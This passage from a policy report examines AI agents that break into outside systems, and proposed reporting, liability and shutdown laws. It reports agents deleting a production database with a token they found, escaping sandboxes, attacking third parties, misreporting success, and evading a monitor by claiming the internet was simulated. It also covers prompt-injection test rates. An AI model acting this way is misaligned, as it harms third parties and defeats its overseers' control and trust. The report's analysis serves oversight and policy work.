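| New York | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Probably not |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Probably not |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | Commerce Department | Probably, if the models were designated |
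| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | Unclear |

### Containment rules and models used inside a company

A third House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create a way to report critical safety incidents and rely on independent evaluators to assess models during training and after release. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced it in July. The bill assumes that outside evaluators will check containment, but Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wants to add explicit rules on what developers must do. Ian Reynolds, who manages AI public policy at Hugging Face, has also called for standardised disclosure.

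Subramanyam's proposal would apply to developers before they release a model, when most of the known intrusions happened. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, also wants safeguards for this period. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. Arnold and Llerena explain that covering internal use may become more important because a developer is usually the first to use its own best model, often with fewer safeguards than customers get, and the gap between internal and public models may grow.

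The state laws already do part of this. Their definition of a critical safety incident also covers models that aren't on sale. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York expressly lets its regulator share these summaries with other governments. California and Illinois give that permission for incident reports but not for the summaries, so a federal agency might never see them.

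Arnold and Llerena warn that a developer can avoid reporting bad results by assessing its models less carefully, unless the law sets minimum requirements for assessments. The draft AI Kill Switch Act also would not cover a company that trained a very powerful model and used it only for its own research, because the company would have no customers and no revenue from the model. The act would cover OpenAI because of the models it sells.

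### Objections to wider reporting

Lower thresholds could produce more reports than regulators can read. This has been enough of a problem in European data protection that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to limit breach reports to high-risk cases and allow 96 hours to file them. Moran's draft could cause similar trouble because it includes attempts to deceive evaluators. If small attempts to falsify records counted, a single large test might produce many reportable events.

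A rule limited to entry into outside systems would produce far fewer reports. Anthropic found only four incidents of that severity in hundreds of millions of transcripts. Developers could report attempts that stayed inside the sandbox as quarterly totals, much as Arnold and Llerena suggest for less urgent events. The risk of too many reports is a good reason to define carefully which incidents must be reported, but it is a weak reason to keep a threshold of 50 casualties.

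Publicity may also hurt companies that disclose incidents honestly. Anthropic's announcement brought it weeks of bad press, while a competitor that never searched its transcripts had nothing to announce. A reporting duty for every large developer would reduce this disadvantage, but only if it also required developers to search their transcripts for incidents.

To encourage candour, Moran's draft would keep reports secret and bar their use as evidence against the company that filed them. Governments could not use the information to regulate that company or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself or to address a risk to national security or public safety. An affected organisation could still sue if it found independent evidence, but the draft doesn't require anyone to tell victims they were affected, so many wouldn't know to look for it.

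American aviation handles a similar conflict by separating two kinds of report. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them, while operators must report accidents to the authorities. A similar system for AI would let developers report near misses in confidence but require them to warn any organisation whose systems their agents had entered. The warning would expose developers to more legal claims, but without it the victim wouldn't know to replace stolen credentials.

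### Objections to a shutdown power

Stopping a popular model would interrupt hospitals, banks and small firms that had done nothing wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing its rules. That requirement wouldn't cover an emergency order, which need only be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. The draft also sets no expiration date for an order. Requiring the secretary to weigh the effect on customers, and to renew the order every few days to keep it in force, would answer much of this objection. Customers that depend on an agent would still need a backup, as they would for an ordinary outage.

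Customers abroad also worry that an American official could cut off a service they rely on. After the June restrictions, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to push back against talk of an American "kill switch", according to a Reuters report cited in *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A published procedure might reassure foreign customers more than an unexplained trade order, but it would also confirm that the power exists.

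Neither the government nor the developer can recall a model that people have downloaded. Lieu accepts this in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) and says the bill as written doesn't affect open-weight models. He has left open the possibility of including them in an "alert system" later.

The limit matters more for attacks by criminals, who can choose a model that nobody can switch off, than for intrusions like those of 2026, which mostly involved models running on computers that the developers or their testers controlled. A shutdown power could also make downloaded models more attractive to businesses that can't tolerate an interruption. Regulators' last practical chance to intervene with an open model is before its release, when they could require testing or delay publication.

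## Do intrusions in tests say anything about ordinary use?

Nearly all the publicly known intrusions began in developers' own tests and training runs, but many of the proposed laws would also cover agents in offices and homes. The case for those laws is weaker if agents break into computers only when someone has told them to hack. Anthropic expects its models to behave better for ordinary customers. There is little evidence from customers, but some of it suggests otherwise.

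### The case for "no"

Anthropic wrote in September that its models would probably not behave for ordinary customers as they had in its four incidents, because those customers don't order cyberattacks. In the tests, Anthropic had told the models to break into a machine, and they attacked the wrong target. An agent asked to correct an invoice would have to start a break-in without being told to.

Customers also get safeguards that the tests lacked. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version says that the company set Fable's filters cautiously enough to block some harmless requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's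 programming agent, has an "auto mode" with a separate filter for dangerous actions.

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts gives this view some further support. Many of the transcripts came from tests that had nothing to do with hacking, and the search found nothing else as severe as the four incidents. But the records Anthropic lists are internal, such as those from tests and training runs, so the search provides little evidence about what happens on customers' computers.

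The safeguards have gaps too. A cyber classifier may not flag an agent that signs in with a password it has found. Auto mode doesn't protect somebody who runs the same model through another company's product.

Anthropic had already seen milder versions of the same faults. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 fixed prices without having been told to attack anything, and rationalised the practice although it had earlier called it unethical. Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, used its access to running programs to search for users' credentials. Anthropic treats the security tests as evidence about its models more generally. In the September system card, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made it less certain.

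Persistence, at least, is easy to find in released products. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5 why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar and then leaving the computer. A few minutes later, the agent opened the page in Firefox and then a test page in Safari. Willison hadn't asked it to use a browser and hadn't thought it could control one that way. Willison reports no harm, and many users would be pleased with this persistence. But the same behavior caused a serious accident at a small software company.

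### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run their business. On 24 April 2026 it had a coding agent working in its staging environment, a separate copy of the service where programmers try out changes. The agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

The agent came across a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a deletion request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the production database, which the live service depended on. The database and its backups disappeared from PocketOS's account within nine seconds.

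OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's collection of AI incidents, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company recovered the database and PocketOS has all its data back. The summary may describe the situation before the recovery.

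The token gave far more access than its purpose required. PocketOS says it created the token to add and remove web addresses, and didn't know that it could also delete data. Railway offers tokens limited to one project or workspace, but this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion requested by software took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to software requests.

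This was the agent's error, because nobody had told it to delete anything. Brinsa notes that PocketOS had given it explicit safety rules. The agent afterwards wrote a "confession" listing the ones it had broken, but this is poor evidence of why it acted as it did, since a model can produce a plausible explanation on request. The agent's permissions explain more, because, as Brinsa points out, it broke its rules but never exceeded its access.

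For the same reason, the accident wasn't an unintended intrusion. The token was valid and belonged to the company running the agent, as did the deleted data. But the agent's behaviour could easily have led to an intrusion. If the file had contained a token for a client's account, the same search could have taken the agent into the client's systems.

An early version of the same model had done something similar in Anthropic's January test, when it used a password it found on a stranger's machine. The test differed in important ways because the model had orders to attack and ran without cyber classifiers. The PocketOS agent had a routine programming job, but it still responded to an obstacle by finding and using a credential.

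### Reports from Spain and India

AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, published on 14 September, announced the first breach notification Spain's data protection agency had received in which an AI agent reportedly carried out the attack. The agent ran on a well-known language model. It looked for weaknesses, logged in, and searched the application for further flaws by itself. It was eventually able to open invoices and change personal data.

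The agency says that a third party appears to have used the agent as an instrument, so a person was probably behind the attack. If so, the case shows that criminals can use agents, but it isn't evidence about whether an office agent might stray from its instructions. The agency also cautions that the information came from the affected organisation and still needed analysis, and that a single notification doesn't establish a trend.

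A month later, CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency response team, published a warning in its *Advisories* about both errors and attacks, and rated it critical. Several AI developers had told CERT-In that their agents had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation. The agents got in with exposed credentials and through cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. They went beyond their assigned tasks and read business records, including personal and confidential data. The agents made these errors while developers, not customers, were running them.

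CERT-In also found criminals using freely available agent tools to attack Indian organisations for money. People directed these attacks, but the tools cut the time between first entry and final damage from days to a few hours. Organisations that fixed only some of their weaknesses suffered larger attacks within days.

The weaknesses behind both kinds of incident were familiar. The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) mentions keys left in source code, configuration files and the histories of public code repositories. An office agent could come across the same keys without hacking skills.

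None of the Indian organisations detected the access. They learned about the agents' errors only because developers reviewed their own records. A small business is much less likely to search its agent's transcripts, so the small number of known intrusions by customers' agents is weak evidence that such intrusions don't happen.

### The attack on Perplexity

An organisation that notices an intruding agent may still be unable to tell whether a person sent it. Perplexity had this problem in late October and early November, when an agent probed its systems for about two weeks. On 2 November the agent sent some 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*. It used more than 40 disposable email accounts and about 290 proxy addresses, which hide where traffic comes from. Perplexity says its controls blocked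 every attempt, and that its own agent platform raised the alarm.

The volume of requests showed that software was sending them, but not what anyone had told it to do. The disposable accounts looked like a criminal's precaution but weren't decisive, because agents had used multiple identities without being asked. OpenAI's agents had posted on the German wikis under thousands of names, and the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test had invented several identities. A search for credentials isn't decisive either, since OpenAI's agents collected credentials at Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test.

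Perplexity found the server behind the campaign while the attack was still going on, and the attacker had left more than 10,000 files on it open to anyone. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that the files included workspaces set up to obtain access to two of the newest AI models through Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers. Stolen credentials would let the attacker use those models at somebody else's expense. The workspaces also listed two other companies as targets, and the agent had obtained cloud credentials from both.

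These files are good evidence that a person directed the attack, but weaker evidence of who chose each step. The campaign ran on Cairn, a free program for penetration testing, in which a company has someone attack its systems to find their weaknesses. Cairn's operator sets a goal, and the program records what its agents learn and assigns them more tasks. In one campaign, a single agent created 276 follow-up tasks over 19.5 hours. The agents recorded 37 lines of attack as dead ends, but in later tasks they returned to 19 of them and tried something new.

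At one of the two breached companies, the agent found a customer's token that somebody had deleted from the code but never revoked, and used it to take control of that customer's workspace. The operator may never have heard of the customer, but the takeover served the goal the operator had set, so it is reasonable to call it part of the attack.

The same kind of entry could also be an accident. Suppose a company legitimately runs Cairn against its own systems, and the agent finds a supplier's token and uses it to enter the supplier's account. The supplier's logs might look much like those of the breached company. Only the operator's instructions and the agent's transcript would show that nobody had intended the intrusion.

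Affected organisations rarely have that evidence. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. Perplexity got its answer from an exposed server, which a more careful attacker would have secured. The Spanish case is less certain because a victim's records may show what an agent did without showing who instructed it.

| Case | Agent's error or person's attack | Evidence |
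|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Agent's error | Accounts from PocketOS and its cloud provider |
| Spain | Probably a person's attack | The affected organisation's notification |
| India, agents under evaluation | Agents' error | Disclosures by the developers |
| India, attacks for money | People's attacks | CERT-In's own investigations |
| Perplexity and two other companies | A person's attack | Files on the attacker's server |

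Blaming the wrong party for an intrusion could distort both the law's response and the statistics. If a victim wrongly assumes that a criminal was responsible, the police will look for someone who doesn't exist, and the developer won't learn that its model needs fixing. A criminal could also falsely claim that an agent had strayed during a legitimate test. An operator can answer such a claim much more easily if it has kept its instructions and transcripts.

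### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text to make an innocent person's agent cause harm. The known intrusions in tests didn't start this way, so they are a poor guide to how well agents resist planted text. Ordinary use may be more dangerous than the tests in this respect, because an office agent reads messages from strangers all day.

The security company Trail of Bits examined Comet, Perplexity's browser, for this weakness. Its write-up, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), divides the product into the user's computer, which holds browsing data and signed-in sessions, and Perplexity's servers, which run the chats and the agent. The assistant's tools can fetch web pages, control the browser and search its history, and they carry data between the computer and the servers. The auditors found that planted text might make the assistant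 use those tools to send out private data from sites where the user was signed in. An audit like this can identify a possible attack, but doesn't estimate how often it would work.

Testers can measure how often attacks succeed by planting hostile instructions in emails or web pages, giving the agent an ordinary task and counting the times it obeys the instructions. In August 2025 Anthropic published results for an early version of its Chrome extension, based on 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded in 23.6 per cent of cases without the company's new safeguards and in 11.2 per cent with them. In one case, an email claimed that the user had to delete messages for security reasons, and before the company added the safeguards, the agent deleted them without asking.

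In November 2025 Anthropic reported a rate of about 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards, against an automated attacker that combined several techniques. The tests had different designs, so the fall from 11 per cent to 1 per cent isn't a precise measure of progress. Both figures come from the company that sells the product and are too old to describe the models now on sale.

Even a 1 per cent success rate would matter to a business that receives many hostile messages. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 100 messages would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since an agent that resists a message once will often resist a copy of it. But an attacker can learn from failures and change the wording.

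Adversa AI's *Perplexity Agent Security Risks* cites an independent test of BrowseSafe, a program that looks for planted instructions before an agent acts on them. Testers disguised hostile text with standard encoding techniques, and 36 per cent of it got past the detector. The share of attacks that succeed could be lower, because the model must also follow the text and the agent must have enough access to do what it demands. If the model obeyed a tenth of the messages that got through, for instance, and the agent had the access it needed, 3.6 per cent of attacks would succeed. Still, the test shows that an operator shouldn't rely on a detector alone.

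### What carries over from tests

The persistence that agents show in security tests clearly also occurs in ordinary use. Willison saw it in a released model with its normal safeguards, and it led to a deleted database at PocketOS. Developers train agents to keep working when something fails, and customers want them to, so there is little reason to expect persistence only in tests.

The test results on found credentials also apply to ordinary use, although the evidence comes mainly from one detailed case. An agent needs no hacking skill to use a token left in a file. Offices also have many such files, while a test contains only what the evaluator put there or failed to close off.

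Agents probably also mistake the scope of their tasks in ordinary use, though in a different form. In a test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it mistook the company for its assigned target. The PocketOS agent was given a task in the staging environment but deleted the production database. Abdelwahab argues that agents often can't reliably tell which systems a business depends on, even when it is obvious to a person. Ordinary requests also tend to be vaguer than test instructions, which makes mistakes more likely.

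Other features of the tests have no close equivalent in most offices. Nobody orders an accounting assistant to break into a system or find a hidden flag, or falsely assures it that the internet is a simulation. Its operator is unlikely to launch tens of thousands of copies on tasks that may be impossible. The long, inventive attacks on Hugging Face and PyPI are therefore much weaker evidence about ordinary use than the simpler cases in which a model tried a password it had found.

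Security companies are an exception, because they tell agents to attack systems as part of their normal work. A vetted customer that uses Claude Mythos for penetration testing is instructing a capable model with looser cyber safeguards to break in. The agent may also need a real internet connection. For these customers, the developers' tests are a fairly close guide to what could go wrong.

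## How often do agents cause unintended intrusions?

Nobody has published a rate of unintended intrusions in ordinary use. The available rates come from tests and range from less than 1 in 20,000 to more than 8 in 10. They differ mostly because the testers counted different events and divided by different sets of runs.

For ordinary use, the evidence consists mainly of lists of incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions*, relaying a Guardian report, mentions nearly 700 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 and a fivefold rise in reported misbehaviour. Neither list includes the number of tasks that went well. Active users of OpenAI's Codex also grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, so a rise in reports doesn't necessarily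 mean that agents misbehave more often.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, comes closest to providing a rate. It found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2 per cent of sessions, and severe cases of agents misreporting success in about 2 per cent. For example, some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Neither figure is an intrusion rate, because the agents misbehaved within the user's own project.

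### Anthropic's searches

In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six runs contained an intrusion, or about 1 in 23,500. Because there were so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from roughly 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 64,000. That range is still too narrow, because four of the six runs repeated one scenario and hit the same company.

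The January incident, which the first search missed, brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic hasn't said how many transcripts that search missed, so outsiders can't simply update the rate.

The wider search covered about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2 per cent, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. Anthropic reports that the review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

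Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, and seven in 9.2 million is about 1 in 1.3 million, a difference of about 50-fold that comes entirely from the choice of total. Neither figure is much use as an intrusion rate. The larger total includes training runs, tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subagents, the helpers that a main agent starts, so one piece of work can produce several transcripts. The smaller total is better, but a web address in a transcript doesn't prove that the agent could reach the site.

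### The AI Security Institute's ten runs

AISI's report confirms that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (8.2 per cent). The number of intrusions is probably lower, because AISI counted actions whether or not they succeeded. Its technical paper, which Willison quotes, calls the attempts "unsuccessful". The clearest case of entry was an agent's brief access to one outsider's isolated environment.

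Treating the runs as independent gives a 95 per cent range of about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent for the underlying rate. The true uncertainty is larger because the runs weren't independent: some agents reused an earlier agent's accounts.

The rate also differed widely between models, so the average depends on which ones AISI tested. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. AISI traces two of the 19 actions to a single Sol run and the rest to Mythos 5, which implies 9 bad runs in 43 for Mythos 5 (21 per cent) and 1 in 35 for Sol (3 per cent). The other five models had none in 44 runs between them, which is still compatible with a rate of several per cent.

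### Why 1 in 23,500 and 1 in 12 can both be right

An agent can't break into an outside system unless it can reach one. The intrusion rate across a testing programme is therefore the share of runs in which an agent can reach an outside system, multiplied by the share of those runs in which it breaks in.

The intrusion rate depends on which runs are counted. Suppose an evaluator carries out 100,000 runs, and 50 of them have both an open connection and a task that tempts the agent to look elsewhere. If 1 in 12 of those 50 leads to an intrusion, the total is about four, or 1 in 25,000 runs overall. AISI gave every agent internet access, so its 122 runs resemble the 50. Anthropic's 141,006 runs are closer to the 100,000. Anthropic selected runs where access was possible, but most of its cybersecurity tests have no internet connection by design.

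Anthropic's six runs would match a rate of 1 in 12 only if about 73 of the 141,006 runs had offered a real opportunity. Anthropic hasn't published how many had a working connection. If thousands did, its models took the opportunity much less often than the agents AISI tested. The two organisations also tested different mixes of models on different tasks, and Anthropic counted entry into real systems, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action.

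Neither rate applies directly to agents used in an office. The 1 in 23,500 rate may be too low because office agents usually have an internet connection, and the 1 in 12 rate comes from agents that were told to hack.

### Replications in simulated environments

After the incidents, Anthropic and AISI both built software simulations of the outside world to find out how often models would do something similar. The simulations let researchers repeat a scenario hundreds of times without hurting anyone.

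In Anthropic's main scenario, a model could solve a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In a second scenario, an agent was given ordinary coding work, such as software and data engineering, that it couldn't finish without probing its sandbox or breaking out of it.

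*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) for AISI, tested eight models on 100 invented hacking exercises, with 200 to 500 runs per model. Each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The measure was how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Four Claude models took part in all three tests.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Attempted sandbox escape in coding work (Anthropic) |
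|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% | 35% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% | 15% |

Mythos 5 did worst in every column, which is good evidence that it is unusually prone to this behaviour. The figures for the newer models are much harder to use. Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in a third of Anthropic's runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only about one of AISI's 300 runs. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Anthropic's test counted creating a fake identity as a severely harmful action. Anthropic's automated auditor, the model that runs the simulation, also tries to draw out bad behaviour, and Anthropic warns that the resulting rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce.

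Anthropic reports its results "out of 150 runs" but does not make clear whether each model had 150. The margin of sampling error for Mythos 5's 82 per cent is about plus or minus six percentage points if each model had 150 runs, and much wider if the models shared them.

The results are also harder to interpret when models recognise that they are in a simulation. In every run where a Claude model did severe harm in Anthropic's hacking scenario, its reasoning treated the environment, or the people in it, as fake. They were fake, so the model might have behaved better in a real network. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of AISI's runs, but in 89 per cent it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

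A model can also look safer than it is if it suspects it is being tested. The newer Claude models often suspected that AISI was testing their alignment, while Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real. A low rate may also mean that the model lacked the means to attack. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but when it held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning. Mythos 5 gave similar reasons when it didn't attack, in one case because it had failed to get an email account.

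AISI's real incident provides a rough check on the simulated rates. In simulation, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs and Sol in 7 per cent. In the real runs, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21 per cent and Sol in 3 per cent, even though AISI counted any unsanctioned action. Mythos 5 had the higher rate in both settings, but the simulated rates were more than twice the real ones, perhaps because each simulated run started after a string of failures.

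Estimating a rate for ordinary use from any of these percentages requires knowing how often ordinary tasks create similar conditions. If 1 task in 10,000 (an invented figure) did, and an agent then overstepped 30 per cent of the time, the overall rate would be about 1 in 33,000. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions arise in deployment, and no one else seems to have measured it.

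### Cheating rates

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of its benchmarks covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 per cent, while Grok 4.7 scored 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gray Swan lists a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0 per cent.

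These are cheating rates, but they are easy to mistake for intrusion rates, especially since Gray Swan files the benchmark under "loss of control". According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The agent's task had given it access to the storage, so this wasn't an intrusion.

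Cheating and intrusion don't always occur together. An agent can cheat by faking a test result without touching anyone else's computer. The architecture practice's agent intruded when it signed in with a hotel employee's old login, but it was honestly trying to deliver an invoice.

There is some overlap between cheating and intrusions, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more serious ones. An experiment by Anthropic supports this argument. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's eight production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38 per cent of runs.

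Even so, a model's cheating rate is a poor guide to how often that model will attack outsiders. Before its own incident, AISI tested five models for cheating on hacking exercises, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Their rates ranged from 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs) to 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). AISI's definition of cheating included attacks on systems outside the task, but also web searches for a ready-made answer. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4 per cent of its runs, yet it never tried to send malicious code to an outsider in 500 of AISI's later simulations.

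### Undercounting

All counts of real incidents depend on somebody noticing them, and Anthropic and CERT-In both reported that the affected organisations often didn't. When they don't, the remaining source is the developers' own records. But before July, even Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had finished. It now monitors such tests as they run.

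Disclosure is also mostly voluntary, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company that reports no intrusions had none, kept quiet about them, or never looked for them.

The searches can miss cases. AI does most of the reading because staff couldn't read millions of transcripts. NIST had people check every instance of successful cheating that its AI-assisted search reported, but it warns that the search may have missed others. It asks readers to treat its figures as what the current tool detected, not as true rates.

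Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the transcript of the Mythos 5 intrusion. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model kept writing, mistakenly, that the internet was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

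The search of 481 million transcripts found the Mythos 5 intrusion again, so it can't have failed in quite this way. But Anthropic already knew about all four incidents the search found, so the results show that it works on cases of that kind, not how many unfamiliar ones it would miss.

Some incidents may also be overcounted, because several of the announcements about Irregular's tests may concern the same affected organisation. Undercounting is probably the bigger problem, but nobody has the data to measure the difference.

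### What data would give a usable rate

Developers would first have to agree on what to count. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which could count as one intrusion or as 700. Counting each affected organisation once per operation would make this one intrusion and prevent large teams of agents from inflating the statistics. Failed attempts would need a separate count.

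The denominator should include only runs in which the agent had a live connection or usable credentials. It should separate tests from customers' work, and runs with normal safeguards from runs with reduced ones. It should measure hours as well as tasks, because an agent that works for a day has far more chances to go wrong than one that books a meeting.

Developers could measure how much their searches miss by planting invented intrusions among the transcripts and counting how many the searches find. People could also read a random sample of the transcripts that the searches marked as harmless.

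To show with 95 per cent confidence that the intrusion rate is below 1 in 100,000, a developer would need to examine about 300,000 independent runs and find no intrusions. If its search caught only half of all intrusions, it would need about 600,000 runs. Even a rate of 1 in a million would mean about 40 intrusions a week if each of the roughly 40 million weekly users of OpenAI's agent products gave an agent one task a week.

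Developers can already calculate such figures from real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic showed signs that a model thought it was in a simulation. Calculating a similar figure for intrusions in customers' work would raise privacy questions, though a developer could publish totals without revealing what anyone had asked for.

Anthropic could improve on the estimate of 1 in 23,500 without new research by publishing how many of the 141,006 runs had a working internet connection and how many times it ran the scenario that accounts for four of the six intrusions.

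## Would the proposed controls have stopped the known intrusions?

Nobody knows how often agents cause intrusions, but some known cases are detailed enough to test the proposals against. Three of the four considered here are intrusions: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI, and Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The fourth, the deletion of PocketOS's database, was an accident inside the company's own cloud account, but it is the best-documented harm by an agent in ordinary use.

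A control can prevent harm, shorten it, reveal it to people who need to know, or compensate whoever suffered it. The table assumes each control was in force at the time and people followed it. It leaves out deterrence. The prospect of paying damages might have made OpenAI more careful, but nobody can say by how much.

| Proposal | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Mythos 5 package | Opus 4.7 and the similarly named company | PocketOS |
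|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed and monitored tests | Probably prevented: an alert would have come more than a day before the break-in | Prevented: the model needed the internet to publish anything | Prevented: the model reached the company through an open connection | No effect: the agent was doing a customer's work |
| Existing law | Might compensate: OpenAI had warnings, but the loss was mostly financial | Might compensate the firm whose database the model entered, if it lost enough to sue over | Might compensate: deleted data may count as damaged property | Depends on contracts, and PocketOS had created the token itself |
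| Strict liability (CLAIM Act draft) | Would compensate: Hugging Face would not have to prove carelessness | Would compensate: the transcript shows that the model caused the entry | Would compensate, once Anthropic had told the company | Might compensate PocketOS's customers, who are third parties |
| Agent identities and protected logs | Little effect: the agents used other people's logins | Little effect: the model opened a new account | Little effect: Anthropic had the records but hadn't read them | Little effect: PocketOS could already tell what had happened |
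| Narrow credentials | Shortened: the agents used one server's credentials to reach many machines | Shortened: a scanner's leaked credentials opened a live database | Little effect: the credentials belonged to the company, not to Anthropic | Prevented, if the token had allowed only changes to web addresses |
| Human approval | Impractical: OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents | Possibly prevented: a reviewer could have refused the upload | Uncertain: the company's name might have misled the reviewer too | Possibly prevented: a reviewer could have refused the deletion |
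| Incident reports | Might have exposed the earlier sandbox escape before the attack | Exposed, but only after Anthropic's search in July | Exposed sooner only if the law also required developers to search transcripts | No effect: the company noticed the loss itself |
| Power to halt a model | Too late: OpenAI made the connection a week after the break-in ended | Too late: PyPI removed the package within an hour | Too late: the runs had ended before anyone noticed | Too late: the deletion took nine seconds |

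The entry for strict liability depends heavily on the bill. The AI LEAD Act would have given none of the affected companies a claim, and a claim under the AI Agent Accountability Act would have depended on whether a test environment counts as a reasonable safeguard.

The case for incident reports is strongest for the Hugging Face intrusion. If the seven-day deadline in the draft AI Incident Reporting Act had run from OpenAI's internal alert of 27 June, OpenAI would have had to report by 4 July, a week before the break-in. But the staff on call let the test continue, so they might not have thought the activity worth reporting. A regulator would also have had to act on the report within days to prevent the break-in.

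A government order to halt the model would have come too late in all four cases. The AI Kill Switch Act would also require a working off switch, which might have been more useful. On 19 July, when agents in later test runs broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, the first alert came at 12:03. According to OpenAI's published timeline, responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents took control of the machine running their container and stole credentials for several internal services. A faster way to stop the tests would have prevented some of that.

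### Tests of safeguards on the known cases

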